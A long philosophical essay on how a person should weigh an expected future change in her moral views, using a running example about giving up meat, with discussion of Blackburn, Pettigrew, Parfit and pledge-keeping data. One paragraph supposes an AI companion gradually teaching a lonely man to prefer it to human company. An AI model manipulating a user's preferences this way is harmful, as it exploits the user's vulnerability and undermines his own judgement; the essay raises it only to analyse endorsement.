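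Simon Blackburn tries to explain what it means to worry that one of your own moral views is mistaken. He is a *quasi-realist*, meaning an expressivist who wants to make sense of ordinary talk about moral truth and error. He admires "information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination, coherence" in a person's thinking. He sees that other people hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he supposes that he may lack them too. When he worries that one of his moral views is mistaken, he is worrying that he would give it up if he improved in these ways.

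If Mara admires the same qualities, she can count her later view as better when she reaches it by becoming better informed or more imaginative, but not when she is just tired of arguing. She doesn't have to agree with the view beforehand. She may now think it is wrong about bacon and still have a reason to endorse the change, because it would come from what she now considers good thinking. Blackburn compares this to standing on one part of a boat while inspecting the rest, an image that goes back to the philosopher Otto Neurath's sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. Mara can also inspect her standards of good thinking, as long as she doesn't try to replace them all at once.

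Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this explains many worries about moral error, but thinks it fails for the most fundamental ones. Suppose a fur trapper thinks that animal pain doesn't matter, and no change he would count as an improvement would lead him to think otherwise. Mara can still think he is wrong, because she can think he has poor ideas about what counts as an improvement. But if her own view that animal pain does matter were just as firmly fixed, she could make no sense of the suspicion that she was wrong. She would have to regard herself as immune to a kind of error that he could make. Egan calls this "unpardonably smug", Blackburn's own phrase for people who exempt themselves from the defects they see in others.

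Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, argues that we can ease this worry by thinking about what sort of vice smugness is. Gamester replies that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is correct. In that case, if the trapper's outlook is reasonable, Mara doesn't have to say that he is definitely mistaken and she definitely isn't. This removes the smugness, but people who are sure that hurting animals is wrong don't usually think that the question has no definite answer. She and the trapper may also disagree about whose outlook is reasonable.

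The objection isn't urgent for Mara, since a view she expects to abandon within five years is hardly fixed. But a similar asymmetry exists between her present and later selves. She can easily imagine having bad ideas in five years about what counts as an improvement, but she can't dismiss all her present ideas about it, because she would have nothing left to judge them with. Blackburn's account therefore gives the present Mara an advantage merely because she is the one judging. She can reduce this advantage by relying on standards that both selves would accept. If both think that a person should hear the other side before condemning anything, and the later Mara never hears it, then both have a reason to doubt the later view.

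### Different procedures, different selves

Idealising subjectivists have to say how to turn an actual person into an ideal one. Gloor imagines a pleasant house by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser programmed to stay as neutral about values as it can. A visitor can run simulated copies of herself to find out what she would value if she had read the same authors in a different order, or had grown up in a richer or poorer family. When she has finished, she states her values or lets a copy state them for her.

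But the copies might disagree. Imagine that one copy of Mara works on a pig farm for a year and then reads the case for vegetarianism, while another reads it before working on the farm. The first is used to the farm by the time she reads the arguments, and she finds them sentimental. The second can't stop thinking about the arguments while she works, and she finds the farm unbearable. Both have the same information, and each is satisfied that she has thought it through. Gloor suggests that the order could matter because a person may become more attached to a principle each time she fits it with everything else she knows, which would favor the principles she meets early.

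Mara would also have to make choices about the house. If she lived there alone for years, loneliness might affect what she came to value, but any companions she brought would influence her too. Time stands still outside while she thinks, so there are no factory farms to shut down, and Gloor suspects that people would be less likely to devote themselves to a cause in such a place. It is hard to say whether this calm would correct Mara's judgement or distort it. A realist can at least say that the answer depends on which condition would bring her nearer the truth. An idealising subjectivist thinks the right procedure determines what is valuable for Mara, so he can't choose the procedure by checking whether it gets her values right. Letting her choose the procedure she likes best now would give her present self the final say again, and picking the one her ideal self would choose requires already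 knowing which self is ideal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Gloor quotes, doubts that idealisation can supply a single authoritative standard. He thinks people can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. "Ultimately, it's on you," he writes. This seems right where the possible versions of Mara disagree, but they probably won't disagree about everything. If nearly every version of her who knew more about pigs thought worse of keeping sows in crates, she would have a strong reason to think worse of it now, even if those versions were divided about hunting.

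### Conservative and open-minded reflection

If reflection can lead a person to more than one moral view, she has to decide how much to let it change her. Gloor describes a range of strategies. Someone with a *conservative* strategy has formed convictions and guards them. Someone with an *open-minded* strategy tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions. A person can also be conservative about some questions and open-minded about others.

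A conservative person knows roughly where her reflection is heading, so she can get on with acting on her values. But she may hold on to a mistaken view. Gloor points out that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. If Mara is living through one, a firm resolve to keep her present views could stop her from ever finding out.

Open-minded people run different risks. An argument may persuade them by exploiting a weakness in how human minds work. Gloor imagines a piece of candy so delicious that people who have eaten it give up all their other values to get more. To them it might feel like being convinced of a new morality, while anyone watching would think something had gone wrong. Open-minded reflection may also never finish. Gloor thinks that deciding what to value might always feel much as it does today, with one judgement call after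 another, even though people tend to hope that the right answer will become obvious once they know enough. An open-minded person who wants an answer has to commit herself to something at some point. Otherwise she may end up with what he calls *under-defined* values, meaning that nothing about her settles which of several sets of values is hers.

He also argues that nobody can put off all commitments until the end, because choosing how to reflect is already a commitment. It seems odd for a woman to trust herself to design a long programme of simulated lives but not to answer moral questions, which are much more familiar to her. This is a good argument against waiting until reflection is over to form any convictions. It is less persuasive against moderate caution, since Mara has an obvious motive to misjudge whether eating bacon is wrong but no particular motive to misjudge which of two books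 to read first.

Some people think that open-mindedness is safer whatever the truth about morality. If there is one correct answer, a person who stops reflecting early may miss it, and if there isn't, they say, she loses nothing by continuing. Gloor accepts this for people who have no settled convictions, but thinks that people who have them stand to lose something. He compares them to a dedicated marathon runner who realises that "fit" can mean fit like a marathon runner or fit like a sprinter. She has no reason to stop training, and if she gave up marathons while she waited for the true meaning of fitness, she would lose something she cared about.

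Mara is more like someone who has just taken up a sport. She thinks eating meat is probably fine and isn't committed to that view, so she can easily keep an open mind about it. But if a course of reflection left her indifferent to cruelty, she would do better to distrust the reflection than to give up her belief that cruelty is bad.

### Preferences about preferences

Mara could avoid having to design an ideal self by asking what she already wants to be like. *Second-order preferences* are preferences about which preferences to have. Giang, who takes everything seriously, has one when he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who enjoys reality television and spy novels but would rather enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. Pettigrew considers a proposal, close to one made by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, that people whose values may change should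 defer to their second-order preferences. On this proposal, a change in someone's values is an improvement if it makes him more like the person he wants to be.

This gives a sensible answer in Giang's case. But second-order preferences often change together with first-order ones. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers to have no children and approves of that preference. If she became a parent, she would prefer being one, and would approve of that preference too. Mara may be similar. She would now rather not become someone who worries about pigs, but in five years she may be relieved that she did. The proposal doesn't settle which of these second-order preferences she should follow. She could look for a third-order preference to decide between them. For example, a man who wants to like Handel might dislike himself for the snobbery of wanting to. But a third-order preference could change as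 well, and hardly anyone has preferences above that level.

Pettigrew also denies that second-order preferences have any special authority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but disbelieves that it is below 30°C has to change something, but she could restore consistency by giving up either opinion or revising both. Giang could likewise resolve his conflict by learning to enjoy jokes or by no longer wishing that he enjoyed them. Sometimes a person should give up the wish. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and condemns himself for it, because everyone he knows regards it as stealing. He wishes he were the kind of boy who would turn Jim in, but he would be a worse person if he were.

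Pettigrew allows that stepping back from one's values can expose faults in them, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A second-order preference deserves more respect when it comes from noticing a fault. If Mara can't find any good reason to treat pigs differently from dogs, and therefore wishes she cared about pigs, she should take the wish seriously. But she could take her failure to find a reason seriously even if she had never formed the wish.

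### How the change came about

Another proposal is to judge a change by its history. The philosopher John Christman has defended such a test as an account of autonomy. Roughly, a value is a person's own if she would not reject the process that gave it to her once she understood that process. Her reflection must also be reasonably free of self-deception and of any influence that stops her from thinking clearly.

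Mara can use this test in advance by writing down how her view is likely to change. She would probably accept an account like "I got to know some pigs, and I kept noticing what I was eating", but resent one like "They stopped inviting me until I agreed with them". The test works especially well on influences that depend on secrecy. If her friends had secretly agreed to look hurt whenever she ordered meat, and she would abandon her new opinion if she found out, she has little reason to call it an improvement.

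But a person can accept the whole history of a terrible view. A man who comes to despise poor people through many years of freely chosen reading may find nothing to object to in how he got there. This isn't a flaw in Christman's test, which is about whether values are a person's own, but it means that passing the test can't show that a view is right.

People can also hate how they came to hold a view that they should keep. A driver who kills a cyclist while reading a text message may come to see how reckless he used to be. He wishes the crash had never happened, but he is right that he was reckless. When Mara applies the test, she should therefore ask whether she objects to the process as a way of forming opinions, not whether she would have liked to go through it.

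Mara also has to decide whether her present or later self gets to object to the process that changes her views. A person who has been indoctrinated thoroughly enough will be grateful for it. Christman's conditions on clear reflection should exclude the worst cases, but ordinary friendship also changes how people reflect. It would be safer to require that both selves accept the process. Her present self would judge it before going through it, and her later self would judge it knowing what it was like. But her present self should be allowed to object only to the method, because if she could also object to the conclusion, no process that proved her wrong would pass.

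Researchers who study AI systems that influence people's preferences have met the same difficulty when trying to define endorsement formally. On one definition, a person endorses a change if she approves of what happened to her, judging by the preferences she has at the end. But those final preferences may themselves result from undue influence. If an AI companion gradually taught a lonely man to prefer it to human company, he might approve of the whole process, and his approval would count as endorsement.

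### Why later does not mean better

A view doesn't count as better under any of these standards just because it came later, although people often argue as if it did ("in fifty years everyone will think this is barbaric"). *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) compares two theories about why past moral views look so bad to us. The *arc of history* theory is that cultures tend to move towards better values, slowly and with setbacks. The *random walk* theory is that values drift in no particular direction, and earlier values look worse only because we judge them by the ones we happen to hold now.

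He imagines a culture with 26 values, each ranging from −1 to +1. For example, one society might rate racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. A random walk in these values could create a convincing illusion of progress. Suppose each value moves up or down by 0.01 every year, with equal probability. Most of these steps cancel out, so a typical value moves by about 0.1 in a century and about 0.2 in 400 years. People 400 years ago would therefore differ from us about twice as much as people a century ago, and four times as much as people 25 years ago. Anyone who measured history by today's values would find that, on average, each generation had come closer to getting morality right. Future values would drift away from ours in the same way, so the future would get steadily worse by our standards, even though the people living in it would look back on centuries of improvement.

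Schwitzgebel suggests testing the two theories by surveying moral values in many cultures over centuries or millennia, though he thinks this would be difficult to do well. If the correct value for racial equality is +0.8, the arc theory predicts that cultures near +0.8 will tend to stay there and that cultures at −0.6 will gradually move up. If values drift at random, no position should be especially hard to leave, and trends should reverse as often as they continue.

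The results would be hard to interpret. A value close to +1 has more room to fall than to rise, so extreme values would tend to move back towards the middle even in a random walk. Cultures also conquer and imitate one another, so their values could converge whether or not the shared values were good. Even a clear trend might not be a moral one. Schwitzgebel credits Francois Kammerer with suggesting that capitalism might give history its direction.

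That last possibility matters most for Mara. If her values were only drifting, she couldn't predict which way they would go. Her forecast can be sound only if something, such as a good argument or five persuasive friends, is moving her values in a particular direction.

When a person changes her mind, she can usually remember at least some of her old reasons and compare them with the new ones. A society, though, can lose a moral view without anybody changing their mind, because the people who hold it die and their grandchildren never take it up. So future generations' condemnation of something is weaker evidence against it than a careful person's change of mind.

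### Trying to anticipate moral progress

Some later moral views may be better than current ones, though not simply because they are later, and it would be useful to find them early. In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) wants to make decisions that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. He argues that common sense has a terrible record in ethics. He quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who notes that people once regarded beating your wife and children as a father's duty and treated homosexuality as a hanging offence. Appiah thinks our descendants will probably be just as baffled by some of the things we do.

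Some readers objected that what Karnofsky calls moral progress is only random change, which we approve of because we live after it. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky answers that by progress he means the changes the reader considers progress, not whatever happens next. The reader might consider them progress because they bring people closer to an objective truth or because they come from better knowledge and reasoning. Karnofsky doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares a great deal about what he would think if he had learned and reflected more. He accepts that someone who regards the acceptance of homosexuality as only a change of taste disagrees with him and will have no use for his project.

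This answer avoids treating a view as better just because it came later, but it can't prove to a sceptic that there has been any progress. As in Blackburn's position, a person's own standards determine which changes count as improvements.

Karnofsky tries to get ahead of moral progress by looking for places where intuition is likely to go wrong. People tend to believe what suits them or what their community believes, mistake disgust for moral insight, and get confused by complicated situations. He therefore suggests deriving other moral views from a few principles that have stood up to a lot of scrutiny. One is *sentientism*, the idea that anything capable of pleasure and suffering matters morally. Another is a thin version of *utilitarianism*, which requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits or harms. If Mara gave a pig's suffering a hundredth of the weight of similar suffering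 in a person, she would have to treat the suffering of 1,000 pigs as seriously as that of ten people.

Karnofsky compares this approach to science, where a simple law of gravity predicts unfamiliar cases much better than gut feeling does. But physicists could check the law of gravity against falling objects before they relied on it elsewhere. The closest thing to a check in ethics is the record of people who reasoned from such principles in the past. Karnofsky mentions Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian who died in 1832. Bentham supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and was an early advocate of animal rights.

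Bentham's impressive record is weaker evidence than it looks. He is famous partly because so many of his causes won, and we judge his opinions by the standards of the side that won. A fairer test would include all his contemporaries who derived their ethics from a few simple principles, even those who reached conclusions we find repellent. Karnofsky has reservations about the track record too. Moral concern has also narrowed in some ways. Many people used to feel strong duties to their ancestors and gods that most of their descendants don't feel, and whether that was progress depends on the standard we use to judge it.

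The list of likely distortions is probably more useful to Mara than the principles, because she can use it without becoming a utilitarian. If she does adopt sentientism, she will have to accept conclusions that her friends may not want to accept. Karnofsky notes that this kind of reasoning leads some people to give high priority to animals, possibly even insects. Mara could take the conclusion about insects as a sign that the principle is wrong, or as another uncomfortable truth she would rather avoid. Karnofsky worries that much of his own discomfort with such conclusions is only a fear of seeming weird. But he has reservations about the approach, and he won't let it override his commitments to keep his word and not deceive people.

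## Deciding what to do before the change happens

Mara has to eat something tonight, whichever standard she uses to compare her two views. She could adopt the later view now, act on a compromise, investigate first, or keep both courses open. She could also bind her later self by acting now to limit its choices. Which option makes sense depends largely on what would cause her view to change.

### Acting while still unsure

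Mara's choice would be easier if she knew what would cause the change. She should correct a mistake at once, start learning a skill she lacks, and keep her present view if only pressure would change it.

Usually, though, she will be left with some credence in each view, and a compromise may be better than acting fully on either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.2, and that a year of eating it would be 30 units bad if it is wrong. She would lose 10 units of pleasure and convenience by giving up meat altogether. If she gave up only pork and chicken from factory farms, she would lose 3 units and avoid two thirds of the wrong.

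| | Cost if eating meat is wrong | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep eating meat | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Give up factory-farmed pork and chicken | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Give up meat | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The compromise has the lowest expected loss, even though Mara thinks eating meat is probably fine. With these numbers, it remains the best choice as long as her credence that eating meat is wrong is between 0.15 and 0.7. The calculation assumes that she can measure wrongdoing and inconvenience on one scale, which is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that nobody should risk a serious wrong for a pleasant dinner would reject that assumption and give up meat at a much lower credence.

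Investigating may be better still. Suppose a month of reading and farm visits would leave Mara with a credence of either 0.8 or 0.05, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of 0.8. At 0.8 she would give up meat, a loss of 10, and at 0.05 she would keep eating it, with an expected loss of 1.5. The average loss is 3.2, compared with 5 for the compromise, so investigating is worth up to 1.8 units to her. She can act on the compromise in the meantime. She gains this only if the investigation responds to the merits of the question, and a month at a retreat run by her friends might raise her credence to 0.8 regardless of what is true about pigs.

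Keeping both courses open matters most when a choice is hard to undo. Suppose Mara's brother is opening a smokehouse and asks her to invest her savings in it for ten years. She might enjoy being a part-owner now and hate it in five years. Even if she doubts her forecast, she could ask for a way to take her money out early.

Someone who doesn't know what would change her moral view takes a risk by binding herself to it now, because she could be held to it even after finding a good argument against it. Binding suits someone who expects to understand the question just as well later, but to care less or give in more easily.

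### Weighing past, present and future selves

Mara might also expect to care about different things later without either set of values being mistaken. Pettigrew thinks a person should then give some weight to both. He compares a person to a company made up of all her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self uses her own credences about what will happen, but she values each outcome by taking a weighted average of how much the different selves value it. She then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

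Fernando, who expects to lose interest in charity by the time he retires, can use this method to decide whether to sign away 10% of his pension. Suppose donating is worth 10 to him now and will be worth 3 to him later, while not donating is worth 4 now and 6 later. He gives his later self a weight of *w* and his present self a weight of 1 − *w*:

Donating: 10(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 10 − 7*w*

Not donating: 4(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 4 + 2*w*

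Donating is better if *w* is less than two thirds. With equal weights, for example, donating scores 6.5 and not donating scores 5.

Fernando therefore doesn't need an exact weight, but even a rough one is hard to justify. Suppose he is 60, will retire at 65 and expects to live to 90. If every remaining year counts equally, his retired self gets 25 years out of 30, or 83% of the weight, and he should keep the money. If the 30 years in which he has already cared about charity count too, his retired self's share falls to 25 out of 60, or 42%, and he should donate.

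The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least when earlier selves made sacrifices. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother made sacrifices to educate her and hoped she would go to university. If Roshni is almost undecided, it seems reasonable for her to let that hope decide the matter. Blandine worked for years towards a life in music and has just lost all interest in it. Her earlier efforts also won her a place to study physics, so Pettigrew thinks she may give her old ambition some weight. Fernando's earlier selves earned his pension, which gives them a similar claim.

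One can object that Blandine, unlike Roshni's grandmother, abandoned her ambition. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's earlier selves didn't change their minds either, because they ceased to exist still holding their values. But anyone who doubts that a person is a series of selves will find this answer harder to accept than the conclusion it is meant to support.

Pettigrew also suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and beliefs, and to selves whose values are closer to hers. We tend to think that people have sold out if they drop their values as soon as other values would be easier to satisfy. Weighting by closeness also limits the influence of an extreme later self. If the retired Fernando valued keeping the money at 60 instead of 6, not donating would come out ahead once his weight exceeded about 10%. Pettigrew replies that such distant values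 should get less weight, and he thinks this offsets the higher number, so Fernando still donates. But that is true only if the weight falls fast enough, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how much weight a person gives their different selves. In a 2021 blog post, he describes something like a moral duty to give future selves some weight, since present decisions affect them, but he allows a wide range of weights.

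For moral views, similarity to a person's present values can be a bad guide to how much weight their later values deserve. If Mara's later values differ greatly from her present ones because she has understood something about pigs, the difference is no reason to discount them. Pigs also have interests that don't depend on how she weighs her present and future selves. Pettigrew's method seems better suited to choices such as Aneri's career, where the main question is how well a life will suit the person living it.

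### Refining values before acting

Before averaging her values, a person could try to work out more precisely what they are. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that this is worth doing under certain conditions. The paper's example is an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first each thinks any gain for one is a loss for the other. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

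In the simplest version of the theorem, a person's favourite option, A, could turn out in either of two ways that she hasn't yet distinguished. After reflection she will value them at u₁ and u₂. If she chose A without distinguishing them, there would be a probability *q* of getting the one worth u₁. London and Mohseni assume that her present value for A equals the average value she expects it to have after reflection:

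U₀(A) = E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂]

Here E is the average over everything she might discover. They also assume that she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, and that reflection is free. So she should expect her best option after reflection to be worth strictly more than her best option now. The larger of two numbers is greater than an average of them, unless they are equal, and reflection lets her choose the larger number instead of accepting the average. The result parallels a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that, under broad conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected utility.

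Suppose Fernando has never asked himself whether he would want the donations to continue if one of his children became seriously ill. He could make the gift unconditional or include an exception for illness. He expects one option to turn out to be worth 12 and the other 8, but he doesn't yet know which. If he would otherwise be equally likely to end up with either, donating is worth 10 to him on average, and thinking the question through gains him 2 by letting him choose the better option.

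Reflection usually takes effort, so London and Mohseni add a rule for when to stop. If each round takes the same effort and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, a person should continue as long as the next round's expected gain at least makes up for the effort. If the expected gains are 2, 1 and 0.5 and the effort of each round counts as a loss of 0.6, Fernando should stop after two rounds, for a net expected gain of 1.8.

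They also show that reflection can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values without settling how much each one matters. Mara wants to spare animals and to keep the peace at her brother's table. Refusing his roast seems to help the animals but hurt the peace. Instead of refusing it in front of everyone, though, she could quietly bring a dish that the whole family likes, which might be better than eating the roast for both the animals and the peace. The theorem guarantees only a chance of finding such an option, and only if she isn't already certain that none exists.

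The theorem doesn't cover most of the changes that worry Fernando and Mara. London and Mohseni model people who specify more precisely what they already endorse, and they set aside experiences that transform what a person wants. Their model covers Clara's discovery that honesty also rules out misleading people with true statements, but not Fernando's loss of interest in charity. Their first assumption also excludes anyone who expects an option to look worse, on average, after reflection. If Mara expects to think less of eating bacon after reflecting on it, she violates the assumption until she lowers her current opinion of it.

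The proof also assumes that the values a person has after reflection deserve her trust. A man whose friends gradually persuade him that cruelty is funny might think each step refines his sense of humour, and nothing in the mathematics would show that he was wrong.

### Parfit's Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Derek Parfit imagines a man who tries to prevent his later values from taking effect. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he has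 become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows for exceptions when something clouds the recipient's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him. But the husband is calm. Parfit suggests that the wife may still consider herself bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her. This relies on Parfit's view that what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When the links are weak, it can be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

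*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that Parfit can't apply this idea to the husband's release of his wife and ignore it elsewhere. If a self can bind only itself, the young man wasn't entitled to sign away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has also changed over the years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. If she has kept enough of her old self to be partly bound, her husband has presumably kept enough of his to be partly able to release her. Beck adds that she made her marriage vows to the young man too, so if he no longer exists, she is his widow and not the wife whose consent the document requires.

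Beck acknowledges that Parfit could avoid the last problem if the couple had promised to love each other's later selves as well. The others are harder to answer, particularly the one about the land. A man can spend his own savings and leave his later self poorer, but the young Russian is giving away land he doesn't yet own.

We may also sympathize with the wife's refusal more because we want the peasants to have the land than because we think her husband has become a different self. Suppose the young man had been a fierce defender of noble privilege, had made her promise never to let him give the land away, and had grown kinder with age. On Parfit's account, she should feel just as bound to refuse him, but many people would want her to let the peasants have the land. In the version Beck quotes, from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the young man calls his later self "corrupted",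 a word that the 1973 version doesn't use. Whether it is right to bind a later self seems to depend partly on whether that self's values would be worse, which we can't determine by asking whether it is a different self.

Binding is easier to justify against temptation than against a real change of values. Pettigrew contrasts two atheists who ask for a priest. Bill asks on his deathbed because he is terrified. Brenda is converted by the sight of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and asks as she is dying after a car accident on her way home. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still holds his old values and that fear is interfering with them, while Brenda's values have changed, so she may reasonably call the priest. If a friend had promised both of them to keep priests away, the friend would have a much better reason to keep the promise to Bill, but would still have to be very sure that Bill was only frightened.

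### Whether a later self would know better

Robin Hanson's objection to binding is simpler and, as with Fogel, rests on the later self being just as rational and better informed. In *Future Self Paternalism*, he noted that people usually justify restricting someone's choices by saying that the person is ignorant or irrational. Toby Ord wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least 10% of their income to charities working in poor countries, but neither justification seemed to apply to them.

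Ord replied that he was mainly guarding against caring less, not against changing his mind. But he admitted that he might later believe that keeping the money was right, and that he would then need to compare the biases of the young with those of the old.

His pledge also bound him only weakly. He would feel bad about breaking it for a poor reason, and other people would think less of him, but he could still break it for a very good one. If he needed a year's salary to stay alive, he would spend it on that and do more good later. He agreed that a pledge with no such exception would be easier to criticize as overconfident.

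This seems a good answer if Ord can tell a loss of motivation from a change of judgement. But he might one day give less because he has a disabled child to support, and to him now that could look like caring less about the poor. An escape clause helps because it lets his later self give reasons he can't foresee now. It also lets his later self make excuses, so the pledge works best if other people will hear those reasons and can object.

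*More On Future Self Paternalism* adds that the present self only needs to be wiser than the later self at its weakest moment, not wiser in general. It also points out that present choices inevitably shape a later self's situation. Fogel would have influenced his later views whether he took the job or refused it.

### How many people keep their pledges

Giving What We Can, a charity that Ord co-founded, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) reports that only about 30% of people who take this pledge are recording donations on the charity's platform five years later. Some of the rest may still be giving, since they aren't required to record their gifts, but the charity's surveys of people who don't record donations found no meaningful sign that most of them are. Even if a third of these non-recorders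 still gave something, only about 53% of all pledgers would be giving after five years.

Using new data and a different method, Whitfield found that the average pledger's donations fall over time, mostly because people drop out. Giving What We Can's previous evaluation had found that they stayed stable or rose. The charity's newer *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that people drop out even faster than Giving What We Can had estimated, though those who stay give more over time.

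Older evidence covers people who left effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *Empirical data on value drift* describes a small, informal sample in which about 30% of the more dedicated people drifted away, compared with about 60% of the less dedicated. Many of those who drifted away had started work, moved to another city, married or had children. Benjamin Todd's 2020 review, *More empirical data on value drift*, also led him to expect highly engaged people to drop out less often. He counted people as dropping out only if they had left both the community and the kinds of work it considers most useful, and he didn't assume that their values had changed.

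Ord and Fogel were right that commitments to donate often lapse, but it is less clear that Ord was right about why. A person who stops recording donations may have lost her job, decided that the charities don't work, or stopped caring. Starting work or moving house is not an argument against giving, which suggests that much of the change doesn't come from better information. Having a child, however, may give someone good reasons to spend money differently.

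We also can't tell from these figures how much the pledge itself helps, because we don't know how much similar people would have given without one. Giving What We Can found that people who take a trial pledge before the full one are much more likely than the average pledger to keep it. Perhaps the trial teaches them to live on less, or perhaps people who would have dropped out anyway never go on to the full pledge. Either way, someone thinking of binding herself can learn something from a trial.

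### Predicting failure without excusing it

Planning around your own weakness may seem like a way to avoid responsibility for it. On this view, if Ord can give the money later, he should simply decide to. The philosopher Berislav Marušić uses the term *epistemic evasion* for predicting what you will do when you should be deciding what to do. White thinks this objection goes too far. Suppose you usually say something cruel when you phone your mother, so you send her an email on Mother's Day instead. You can accept full responsibility for anything you would say on the phone and still recognise that you may break a resolution you make now once you are talking to her.

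But people can also use predictions as excuses. White's example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will reveal his friend's secret sooner or later, so he may as well tell it now, when it would make him popular.

To separate these cases, White proposes that you may use a prediction of your own failure to justify a second-best act only if your reasons for that act don't conflict with doing what would be best. Sparing your mother's feelings meets this condition, because it is also a reason to phone her and be kind. Pierre's wish to be popular doesn't, because he would have to set it aside to keep the secret. Fernando may sign up to the pension scheme because he expects to become less generous. His reason is that he wants to help the poor, which he would also do if he stayed generous. But he can't justify stopping his donations today and buying a boat by predicting that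 he will lose interest in charity anyway.

Patty, another of White's characters, is trying to give up smoking, but she keeps a nearly full packet so that she won't have wasted $10 if she starts again. Keeping it makes her more likely to fail, though she isn't taking advantage of her weakness as Pierre is. White isn't sure whether her case calls for another rule, since throwing the packet away may simply be the better bet when she has so much to gain by quitting. He is inclined to think that a person with a difficult goal should care more about improving her chances than about limiting what she loses if she fails.

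Predictions can also encourage people to do the right thing. Hieronymi points out that confidence in your future resolve may be a crucial part of your reason for becoming a whistle-blower or adopting a child.

White's rule works well when people would agree afterwards that they had failed, as someone who shouts at his mother usually does. Parfit's Russian, in later life, doesn't think keeping his land is a failure, so anyone who applies the rule to him has already sided with his younger self.

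### What Mara should do

If good reasons would produce the whole change, Mara should revise her view now. On her original 80% forecast, her credence should rise to at least 0.72, just high enough for her to give up meat entirely, given the figures assumed in the table. On the 34% forecast, it should rise to at least 0.31, so she should give up factory-farmed pork and chicken and keep looking into the question.

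If her friends would bring about the change whatever its merits, she has no reason to change her credence from 0.2. The compromise is still her best choice at that credence, but she would be choosing it for the sake of the animals. She shouldn't vow never to become a vegetarian, because the friends who pressure her may also give her good reasons.

If she mainly lacks cooking skills, she should take lessons. Suppose they cut the burden of giving up meat from 10 to 4, and the burden of the compromise from 3 to 1. Giving up meat would then be better than the compromise at any credence above 0.3, instead of 0.7. At 0.2 she would still choose the compromise, but she should look at the arguments again once giving up meat is less of a burden.

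Becoming attached to a rescued pig, or changing her priorities as Franklin did, would give her no reason to change her general view of meat now, but she should take into account how she will feel later. If investing in the smokehouse is worth 8 to her now and will be worth −12 later, she should invest only if she gives her later self less than 40% of the weight.

Several of these causes probably contribute, and she won't be able to separate them completely. She could then adopt the compromise, start the cooking lessons, turn down the smokehouse, and choose a date next year to review her notes and decide again.

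Suppose she does give up meat, and then predicts that she will drift back to it because it is convenient. Her position is now like Ord's, so a pledge with an escape clause would suit her. She could try it for a month first. If that goes well, she could tell her friends and her brother that she has stopped, and write down what would count as a good reason to start again, such as a serious illness or evidence that she was wrong about pigs, but not a hard week at work. She should also give away the bacon in her freezer, even though she would have to buy more if she lapsed.
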